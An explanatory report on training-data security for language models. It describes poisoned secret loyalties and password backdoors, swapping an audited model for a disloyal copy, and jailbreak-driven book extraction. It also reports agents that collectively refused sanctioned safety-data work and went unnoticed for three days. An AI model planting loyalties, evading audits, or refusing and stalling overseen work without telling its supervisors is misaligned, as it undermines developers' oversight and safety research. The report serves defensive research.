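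Several steps in this argument are untested. In experiments, models have passed on a liking for owls, a habit of replying in French and a tendency to cheat at chess, but not an elaborate plan to serve someone over many months. Those transfers mostly relied on subliminal learning between models with the same starting point. A successor pretrained from scratch would not share that starting point, but a model that writes the data and the code could tamper with training in more direct ways. The argument also requires the loyalty to escape detection. Forethought thinks auditors could probably detect such a loyalty in today's models just by questioning them, but expects this to get harder as models become better at keeping secrets. The spread of a password from copy to copy is also conjecture. Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when models match human experts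 at AI research.

Forethought's three plans for defence differ in how much security the developer has.

| | Audits the finished model | Prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Forethought suspects that leading developers are currently at Plan C. An attacker can then skip poisoning, because it is easier to train a disloyal copy of a model and swap it for the one that passed the audit. Better machine-learning methods cannot prevent this, so Forethought would put only about 5% of additional research effort into Plan C, mainly to demonstrate the danger.

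Under Plan B, defenders have to find or remove the loyalty without knowing what went into training. Forethought suggests planting several passwords of their own and then training the model to ignore them, hoping it will ignore the attacker's too. Li and Kim's method, which also starts by planting new backdoors, gives some reason for optimism, but only about simple backdoors. Defenders could also plant a master password meant to override all others and include it whenever the model is in use. Nobody knows whether it would override a password the defenders had never seen.

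Plan A also lets the developer filter the recorded data and search it during an audit. Forethought thinks this gives defenders a strong advantage. That is plausible for crude poison, but the preferences in the Phantom Transfer experiments survived filters whose designers knew the target. Forethought also worries that attackers who can see a partly trained model could design innocent-looking data for it, so it suggests extra care with any data produced midway through training.

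Forethought would put about 55% of additional research into Plan B and 40% into Plan A. It prefers Plan A as a long-term solution. It expects developers to have adopted Plan A by the time the danger is serious, because capable AI could help build the tracking system. But if superhuman AI arrives in the next few years, developers may only have time for Plan B.

Forethought proposes testing the plans with a contest. Defenders choose their filters and audits first, and attackers then try to get a backdoor past them, with more access each time they fail. Once an attack succeeds, it stays fixed while the defenders improve their methods against it. The contest could show which security measures are worth the resources they take, but only for attacks that the researchers think to try.

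### What Anthropic's risk reports say

Anthropic treats tampering by models as a real possibility. Its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Poisoning the training data of future models" among the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. In a passage quoted by NDTV, the company also said it expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch". In a later report, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how it monitors training data. A revision clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

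*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. It lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A secret loyalty activated by a password would be one example.

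These ratings are mostly the developer's own judgement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the outside review, drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. METR had much more access for a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

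The August report also describes models disrupting work on training data, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article. Anthropic had told a group of agents to look for data that would tend to cause misalignment and that human reviewers would probably not flag. One agent wrote in the group's shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others then joined it in refusing to continue. A human supervisor found out three days later, after noticing that progress was slow. Anthropic called the incident concerning. The agents tampered with nothing, and their objection was arguably decent, but a group of models with worse motives could stall safety work in the same way.

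### Cleaning the corpus repeatedly

Young proposes that developers have a model remove harmful documents from its own training corpus, train a new model on what remains, and repeat, in the hope that each model will be a better filter than the last. Young calculates that if each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, (1 − p)^n of the original harmful documents are left after n rounds. If p is 80%, two rounds leave 4%.

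The formula works only if each new model catches some of the harmful documents that the previous one missed, and nobody has tested whether it would. A filter that recognises 80% of harmful documents and always misses the same 20% removes nothing in the second round. Young acknowledges that a model trained on clean data might even get worse at recognising harm.

Young also proves that the process always ends with a model that approves of its entire training corpus. But this follows from the fact that a finite corpus cannot shrink forever, so it would be true of a terrible filter too. A model with a secret loyalty might approve of the very documents that planted that loyalty. Another theorem, which limits how much useful material the process loses, fails without extra assumptions. A filter that deletes the whole corpus loses every useful document, but the formula allows for losing only those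 that are also harmful.

The proposal is attractive mainly because people can read the final corpus, whereas they cannot read a model's weights. Young suggests checking a random sample. If reviewers read 3,000 documents and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the corpus is harmful. But a corpus of a billion documents could still contain almost a million bad ones, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. Sampling can therefore show that most of a corpus is harmless, but it is very unlikely to catch a small amount of poison. Reviewers would also miss documents that do harm only in combination, and Young warns that repeated filtering may leave mostly harm of that kind.

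### Distilling from a model nobody trusts

*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* treats the problem as a mathematical game. A person wants a fast copy of a trusted but slow process, g, such as a careful human expert. A powerful AI that may be malicious supplies the copy, f. A wrong answer on one input, x*, would be catastrophic, and nobody knows which input it is. Before deployment, the person can inspect f, question the AI and ask g for answers. Afterwards, g is no longer available, and the person must decide whether to flag each input as unsafe. To win, the person must always flag x* if f is wrong there, and must flag few inputs if f is a perfect copy and the AI has been honest.

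The theorem is that the person can win with high probability if g has a reasonably short description, f and g run efficiently, and x* is random. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Ask g for its answers on many random inputs, and keep as candidates only the functions that give all the same answers. Almost certainly, every remaining candidate agrees with g on nearly all inputs.
2. When a new input arrives, find out how many of the candidates disagree with f on it.
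3. Flag the input if a large share of them disagree.

Suppose g can be described in 1,000 bits, so there are 2^1000 possible functions. A function that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 70,000 random checks with probability 0.99^70,000. Multiplying by 2^1000 gives a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that any such function passes. Otherwise, every function that passes is wrong on less than 1% of inputs, so most of them can be wrong on the same input for at most 2% of inputs. If f is wrong at x*, most of the functions that passed will almost certainly disagree with it there.

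No person could count so many candidates, so the AI does it. It has to back up its counts in an interactive proof, a series of random challenges that a false claim would almost certainly fail. If the AI refuses to cooperate, the person flags the input.

The theorem shows that a person can sometimes get safe work out of a stronger and possibly hostile AI, but its assumptions are far from real training. Most importantly, x* is random, whereas a real attacker would choose the trigger. The AI also has to do computations that no real machine could do, and must keep supplying proofs after deployment. Finally, the human expert has to answer about 70 checks for each bit of the function's description, which comes to nearly 8 trillion answers for a function as complicated as a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters.

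### Weak supervisors for strong models

People may soon have to supervise models more capable than they are. Researchers study this by having a weak model label the training data for a strong one. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a task, and the strong model would score 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 70% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap between the two scores.

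In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents researched this problem. In about a week, two human researchers found methods that recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

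This is impressive, but the agents could measure their progress only because the correct answers existed. A developer training a model beyond human ability would not have those answers. In such a test, the weak supervisor's mistakes are also accidental, and the strong model isn't trying to exploit them. A strong model with a secret loyalty might learn where its supervisor was unreliable and behave badly only there.

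### The dispute over bootstrapping alignment

Several developers plan to have AI systems do much of the research on aligning their more capable successors, an approach known as alignment bootstrapping. Supporters argue that if AI speeds up the work of making models more capable, it can speed up safety research too. A company that always devotes 5% of its resources to safety would get far more safety research done as its models improved. Safety research might even speed up more than capabilities research, since shortages of computing power may slow capabilities research more. Some supporters think the plan is risky but better than letting a less careful company take the lead.

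Critics reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that nobody has ever relied on systems smarter than people to solve a problem this important. If people cannot align a model, they may not be able to tell whether its alignment research is any good. Critics also doubt that companies will use their models for alignment research when it matters. Most of the companies' human researchers work on capabilities today, and the pressure to stay ahead will probably be stronger when a rival is a few months behind.

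Anthropic thinks that models might discover better alignment methods than people have, but also that today's rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. It says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people can check the work. The case for bootstrapping is strong where a test, a proof or a repeated experiment can show that a result is right, whatever the motives of the model that produced it. It is much weaker for judging whether the next model has hidden aims, because no test can yet rule them out. A developer could accept models' help with work that can be checked, while keeping people, older data and unrelated models involved in looking for hidden aims. This would take longer, and a company with close competitors may not be willing to wait.

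## Can training data be recovered from a finished model?

A finished model can reveal some of its training data. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar and widely repeated facts, but it also stores some passages exactly enough to reproduce them. This is called memorisation, and recovering those passages by querying or inspecting the model is called extraction. Extraction can expose private records, trade secrets or copyrighted books.

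The danger depends on how hard the training text is to extract. A model may output some passages during ordinary use. Extracting others takes many attempts or a way around the model's safeguards. For the rest, an outsider can only estimate whether the text was in the training data, which is known as membership inference.

### Why models memorise

A model can complete "once upon a" from general knowledge of English, but it can predict a stranger's phone number well only by storing it. Unusual strings like this are also the clearest evidence of memorisation. A random guess at a ten-digit number has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right, so a model that outputs the correct number was almost certainly trained on it.

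A model is much more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each copy raises the probability of the same tokens. A small rise per token greatly increases the chance that the model reproduces the whole passage. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, it writes all 50 correctly only 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so 61% of the time.

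Besides repetition, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) lists model size and the amount of context in the prompt as factors that increase memorisation. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, measured the effect of size on the Pythia family of open-weight models, whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of 10,000 email passages and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 50. It matched on 0.76% of passages for the model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3% for the 2.8-billion model and 3.07% for the 12-billion model. Phone numbers that appeared more often in the training data were also easier to extract.

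Removing duplicates from the training data therefore reduces the risk, while repeating high-scoring pages, as Olmo 3's pipeline does, can increase it.

### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted hundreds of passages of training data verbatim from OpenAI's GPT-2, including rare and sensitive text, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The team generated a large amount of text with the model, then picked out the passages that the model could predict unusually easily. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT. Its chat training normally stopped it from continuing a text, but a strange, repetitive request made it output training data.

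In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether a long work could be recovered from a commercial model. In August and September 2025, they gave four models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team used a jailbreak that varies the request until one version works. The table shows the best run with each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

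| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

For comparison, the longest passage that Nasr and colleagues got from ChatGPT was just over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

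Coincidence cannot explain these results. The team counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original text almost exactly and in the right order. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

The results are not typical, though. The team mostly chose books that an open-weight Llama model was already known to have memorised, and most of their experiments still recovered 10% of the book or less. Claude produced more than 94% of four books, two of them out of copyright. The settings differed between models, so the table does not show which one memorised the most. GPT-4.1's figure is low because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The team recovered more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals.

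People can pirate a novel without a chatbot, and $120 is a high price for an imperfect copy. Famous novels probably appear many times in training data, both whole and in quotations, so these results are little evidence of whether a private letter that appears once could be recovered. They are more relevant to private text that people copy into many files, such as a password in a company's code.

### Refusals and filters

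Alignment training teaches a model to decline to recite its training text, and output filters block answers that match known text. In ordinary use, these measures seem to work fairly well. When Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*) asked GPT-4o to write passages based on plot summaries from 81 books, it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row.

Chat training can suppress memorized text without removing it from the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B, both of which Meta released. The pretrained version reproduced a lot of text from the books and the chat version almost none, but further training of the chat version brought most of it back. Further training also made GPT-4o and two other commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That figure includes matches of only five words, so it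 is not comparable with Ahmed and colleagues' 95.8%.

Filters did not stop Ahmed and colleagues either. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but the team found settings that mostly avoided this. They often made hundreds of requests in a row without encountering a filter. A filter also has to recognise the text it should block. A developer can give it a list of published books, but a list of everyone's private details would itself be dangerous to keep.

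### Why one attempt is a poor test

Developers commonly test for memorisation by taking the model's most probable token at every step, as Hayes and colleagues did with the Enron emails. This always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so one attempt is enough. Chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different answer.

In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the model's most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens of a passage, but the next correct token was only the second most probable. The standard test always takes the most probable token, so it failed to reproduce the passage and counted it as safe. With random sampling, the model reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

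If one sample reproduces a passage with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of n independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, a single sample will almost certainly fail, but 230 samples give a 90% chance of at least one success. If p is 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes about 2,300 samples. One success may be all an attacker needs, because some secrets are easy to check. For example, a thief with 230 candidate credit card numbers can test them to find the one that works.

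A developer can measure this risk without drawing hundreds of samples, since p is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the passage's tokens. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the standard test found 1.3% of the Enron passages, but enough sampling could extract 9.04%. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

The standard test can also overstate the risk from someone who makes only a few attempts. In the smaller of these two models, more than 17 samples per passage were needed for 1.3% of the passages to each have an even chance of appearing. Limiting requests is therefore a useful defence, although an attacker can open more accounts.

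### Memory or a good guess?

A model can also write a passage it has never seen, if the passage is predictable enough. One published method counts a quotation as memorised if a search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model write it. The method finds such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) showed that it also finds one for something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model tested, Llama 2, was trained.

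One proposed test compares each suspect passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training. If the model assigns k of N unseen passages at least as high a probability as the suspect one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). This is the chance that a passage the model had never seen would rank as high as the suspect one. If none of 999 unseen passages is as probable as the suspect one, the p-value is 0.001.

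Comparing results with those for unseen text matters most for short passages. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, OLMo 2 32B wrote the next 10 tokens correctly 7.5% of the time. It did the same for 1.8% of unseen passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were probably good guesses.

The same comparison can reveal memorised text that nobody could extract in practice. For one book, Llama 3.1 70B assigned such low probabilities to comparable unseen 50-token passages that any probability above 10^−27 was evidence of memorisation. A passage with a probability of 10^−20 would easily pass this test, but would appear only about once in 10^20 samples. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

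### Inferring what was in the data

A passage that passes Cooper and colleagues' test was almost certainly in the training data, in the same or a very similar form. A passage that fails may also have been there, because models do not memorise most of what they train on. Membership inference is used to look for weaker traces, and finding them can still do harm. For example, if a model was trained only on the records of a clinic's patients, showing that someone's record was included reveals that the person was a patient there.

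The usual evidence is the model's loss on the record, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A low loss alone is not enough, since some texts are easy to predict. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits Shokri and colleagues with the solution, which is to train other models that imitate the target, some with the record and some without it. A strong modern version, the likelihood ratio attack, uses the losses of these reference models to calculate

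Λ = P(loss | record included) / P(loss | record left out)

Suppose the loss averages 2.0 in reference models trained with the record and 2.2 in those trained without it. In both groups, the losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.05, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 2.7, and an attacker who began with even odds would now be 73% sure that the record was included. In a large model that saw the record once among billions, the two averages may be almost equal, and then Λ stays close to 1 whatever the loss.

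Researchers often score membership-inference attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Several studies of language models reported about 0.8 for attacks that needed no reference models. These studies treated older texts as training data and texts from after the model's cutoff date as unseen, so an attack could score well by detecting new topics and phrasing instead of membership. When both groups of texts came from the same source, these attacks often did little better than guessing.

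In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier results were weak because the attacks were weak. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and randomly split texts from a single web collection into training data and unseen data. In ordinary training, where a model sees each text once, the likelihood ratio attack reached an AUC between 0.55 and 0.70. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. Training a small model twice on half as much text raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74, so repetition increases the risk of membership inference too.

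The attack works, but only weakly, and it is expensive. Most of these tests used 128 reference models of the same design as the target, and nobody could afford to train that many for a leading commercial model. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily the attack identified a text as training data and how easily they could extract it, so a developer has to test for each danger separately.

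Testing whether a model trained on a whole collection is easier than testing for one record, because small signals add up. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to an average shift of about 0.18 standard deviations between training records and unseen ones. Random variation hides a shift that small in a single record. In an average over 1,000 independent records, the variation shrinks to about 0.03 standard deviations, and the shift is nearly six times as large. Such a test could help show what a developer trained on, but only if the unseen records are comparable to the collection. If they are newer, for example, the test may detect the difference in age instead of training.

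### Memorised text in court

Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians. An appeal was still pending in July 2026 (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). In July 2026, the same court ruled that the music generator Suno had memorised six songs, and that holding them in a model's parameters counts as reproduction. GEMA had repeated some prompts up to 176 times, but the court required only one recognisable output per song, according to Conventus Law's summary. Suno can appeal. An English court reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon, because Advocate General Szpunar advised it in November that the questions about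 training in its first case on generative AI were hypothetical and inadmissible (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it was trained on. In 2025, two judges found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, but the writers who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. Lemley, who has represented both companies, and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy in a model only where the work is easy to extract. If they are right, future cases could depend on how many attempts extraction takes and whether it requires a jailbreak. The New York litigation against OpenAI was still open in October 2026, when the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief opposing the company's request for judgment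 without a trial.

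## How can a model learn from private data without revealing it?

The easiest protection is to remove private details before training. Deleting duplicates also helps, but deduplication software compares documents or long passages, so it misses the same phone number repeated at the bottom of 500 different emails.

Filters for personal details look for recognisable patterns, such as email addresses and card numbers. A filter that finds 99% of ten million phone numbers still misses 100,000. Many private details have no fixed pattern. If a filter removes a patient's name from a medical note but leaves the job, the village and the rare illness, neighbours can still identify the patient. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that simple anonymisation gives too little protection.

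### A limit on each example's influence

Differential privacy does not require anyone to recognise private details. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one example can change the result of training. Suppose a developer could train on a dataset D or on D′, which is the same except that it lacks one example. Training involves chance, so either dataset could produce many different models. For every set S of possible models, a differentially private training method satisfies

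P(D produces a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(D′ produces a model in S) + δ

and the same inequality with D and D′ swapped.

The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio of the two probabilities. If ε is 0, the example has no effect. If ε is 2, including the example makes any result at most 7.4 times as likely, leaving δ aside. This caps the likelihood ratio Λ used in membership inference at 7.4, so an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 88% sure that the example was included. If ε is 8, the cap is almost 3,000 and the attacker could become 99.97% sure, so the guarantee alone offers little protection.

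The number δ (delta) is an extra probability that allows for rare results where the ratio is higher. It needs to be very small, because a program that picked one of a dataset's n records at random and published it would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it would expose somebody every time it ran.

The differential privacy guarantee holds no matter what people later do with the model, as long as they don't go back to the private data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this post-processing invariance. An attacker can draw a million samples, inspect the weights or train the model further, and the limit on privacy loss stays the same, which refusals and output filters can't guarantee.

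### One step of private training

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of examples. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the model's error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Private gradient descent changes this procedure to limit and hide what each example contributes:

1. Pick a random batch of B examples and compute a separate gradient for each.
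2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed maximum, C, without changing its direction.
3. Add up the gradients.
4. Add random Gaussian noise to every number in the total, with a standard deviation of σ × C.
5. Divide by B and use the result to update the model.

As a formula, with gᵢ for the gradient of example i and z for a list of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the model is updated with

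(1/B) × [Σ min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ + σC z]

Suppose a model with two parameters is trained with C = 1 and σ = 1 on three examples, whose gradients are (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, −0.8) and (6, 8). Their lengths are 0.5, 1 and 10, so only the third is shortened, to (0.6, 0.8). The three gradients then add up to (1.5, 0.4). If the noise happens to be (−0.7, 1.1), the noisy total is (0.8, 1.5), and dividing by three gives about (0.27, 0.5). With a step size of 0.1, training lowers the two parameters by about 0.027 and 0.05.

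Someone who saw the noisy total, (0.8, 1.5), and knew the first two gradients could try to work out whether the third example was included. Without it, the total before noise would have been (0.9, −0.4). By the Gaussian formula, the noisy total is only about 2.6 times as likely with the third example as without it. If the developer had added the same noise without shortening the gradient, the ratio would have been more than 10^23.

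Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so software adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Choosing batches at random reduces the loss because an attacker does not know which steps used a particular example. Large batches help the model learn because the same noise is spread over more examples.

The noise is still a serious problem for large models, because every parameter receives some. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) describes noise that overwhelms the gradient as inevitable in large models. The models can still learn because the noise points in a new direction at each step and mostly cancels out, while the useful part of the gradient recurs.

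### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters that it had pretrained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The corpus of 13 trillion tokens would make about 13 billion such sequences, so δ is close to 1/n, which is higher than ideal. This matters less than it would for the program described above, because with Gaussian noise the protection weakens gradually and whole records are not published.

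Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 × C for each parameter. Google's experiments showed that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise choose.

To measure memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorisation, even when they allowed 10% of the continuation to differ. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages.

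VaultGemma is much less capable than an ordinary model of its size, however, as the benchmark scores show.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the likeliest ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

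Google describes this as the level of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older data and design rather than from private training.

Ramesh and colleagues found that private training especially harms factual knowledge. They had models write articles on scientific topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia. VaultGemma got 39.5% right, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2, which was trained before those Wikipedia articles existed. In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 trained on invented facts with an ε of 13 or less learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times during training. The noise also made models less certain of the next word, which makes wrong answers more likely. Privately trained models therefore tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with false statements.

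No one seems to have privately pretrained a language model larger than VaultGemma by September 2026, when Ramesh and colleagues still used it for their tests. Google's later work has concentrated on private fine-tuning, which needs far less computation. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presents a way for companies to privately fine-tune Gemma models on their own data.

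Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that it does not erase anything the model memorised in pretraining, so calling the result "private" can mislead people. Private fine-tuning makes sense for a hospital adapting a model trained on public text to its own patients' notes, but the noise still limits what the model learns. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI products. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims in the model's writing about those products from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8, which was no better than before fine-tuning.

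### A sequence is not a person

VaultGemma's guarantee treats each sequence separately, even if two are identical, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. The limit for a group of k sequences is e^(kε), so for seven copies and an ε of 2 it is e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. In an article also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many.

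Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on text of this kind in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They used about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. Given the first half of a passage, VaultGemma wrote the second half exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. With five attempts per passage, the figures were 9.8% and 13.6%.

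The researchers could not check whether the passages were in Google's corpus, and a model might guess some of them. But in one case VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code computed from a file, and the chance of guessing those 20 characters is about 1 in 10^24. These results do not violate the privacy guarantee, which never covered repeated text. Google's own test chose passages at random, so it probably included few that appear often.

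A person's details can easily appear in many sequences. Someone who contributes 200 emails to a company's training data gets little protection from a guarantee that covers one email. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect each user where developers know which data belongs to whom. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) compares two ways to do this. Both first cap the number of examples from each user. The developer can then train on random examples with extra noise, or pick random users and treat each user's examples as one contribution.

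A low cap on examples per user reduces the noise but discards more data. For the first method, setting the cap at the median worked well. In tests on a model with 350 million parameters, the second method usually gave better results, and both improved on the model before fine-tuning. So protecting whole users is feasible, but these tests used a small model and did not attempt private pretraining.

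Differential privacy protects people about as well as leaving their data out would, which is not enough if other people's data contains the same information. If three friends mention someone's illness in their own messages, removing that person's account leaves that information in the corpus. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that private information in language has no clear boundary, so no choice of unit to protect, such as a message or an account, can guarantee privacy.

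### Does the guarantee also limit poisoning?

Limiting each example's influence on the model also limits what an attacker can achieve by planting one. Suppose a clean model would have a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour the attacker wants. With an ε of 2, one poisoned sequence could raise this to at most 0.74%, ignoring δ, and three could raise it to at most 40%. With four, the calculated limit is above 100%, so the guarantee provides no useful limit.

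For the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in ordinary models, the factor is e^500, or about 10^217. Those documents averaged more than 1,024 tokens, so they would fill more than 250 protected sequences. Keeping the attacker's gain from 250 sequences below a factor of ten would require an ε of about 0.009. A language model trained with that much noise would probably learn almost nothing.

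The calculation assumes the worst possible attack, and real attacks may do less damage. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) found that private training resisted poisoning better than the theory predicts, though the protection weakened as the attacker added more data. The likely reason, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), is that poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients that point in unusual directions, so shortening the gradients and adding noise affects poisoned examples more than clean ones.

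*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) notes that an early study found differential privacy gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks but had unpromising results against backdoors. Later researchers concluded that it cannot serve as a defence on its own. All of this work predates VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues' privately trained GPT-2 failed to learn facts it saw 900 times, so 250 poisoned documents might also fail to teach a privately trained model a backdoor. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the noise that blocked the backdoor would also keep the model from learning useful facts.

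Private training is a better defence against poisoning that aims to expose other people's data. *Truth Serum* (2022) points out that the guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one, so the limit on what the model reveals about somebody else's record stays the same however many examples an attacker adds.

### Keeping the data away from the developer

Differential privacy limits what a finished model reveals, but the developer who trains it can still read all the data. Other methods hide the data from the developer or from other organisations, and some of them need differential privacy as well.

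| Method | Who can read the original data | What could still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Private training by one developer | The developer | The model, within the limit for the protected unit |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Only the owner of each device | The combined updates and the model, unless someone adds noise |
| Private synthetic data | Whoever trains the generator | The synthetic text, within the same kind of limit |
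| FlexOlmo | Only each data owner | The shared module, unless the owner trained it privately |

In federated learning, phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to many phones, each phone computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates. But an update can reveal the data it was computed from. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) points out that in logistic regression, a simple model, the gradient used to compute the update is a scaled copy of the input.

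Secure aggregation hides each phone's update from the server. Suppose two phones have updates of 5 and 7 and share a secret random number, 100. The first phone adds 100 to its update and sends 105, and the second subtracts 100 and sends −93. The server can add these to get the total, 12, but can't work out either phone's update. The trained model could still memorise something from one phone, so developers also add noise. In Google's earlier system, users had no way to check what the server did.

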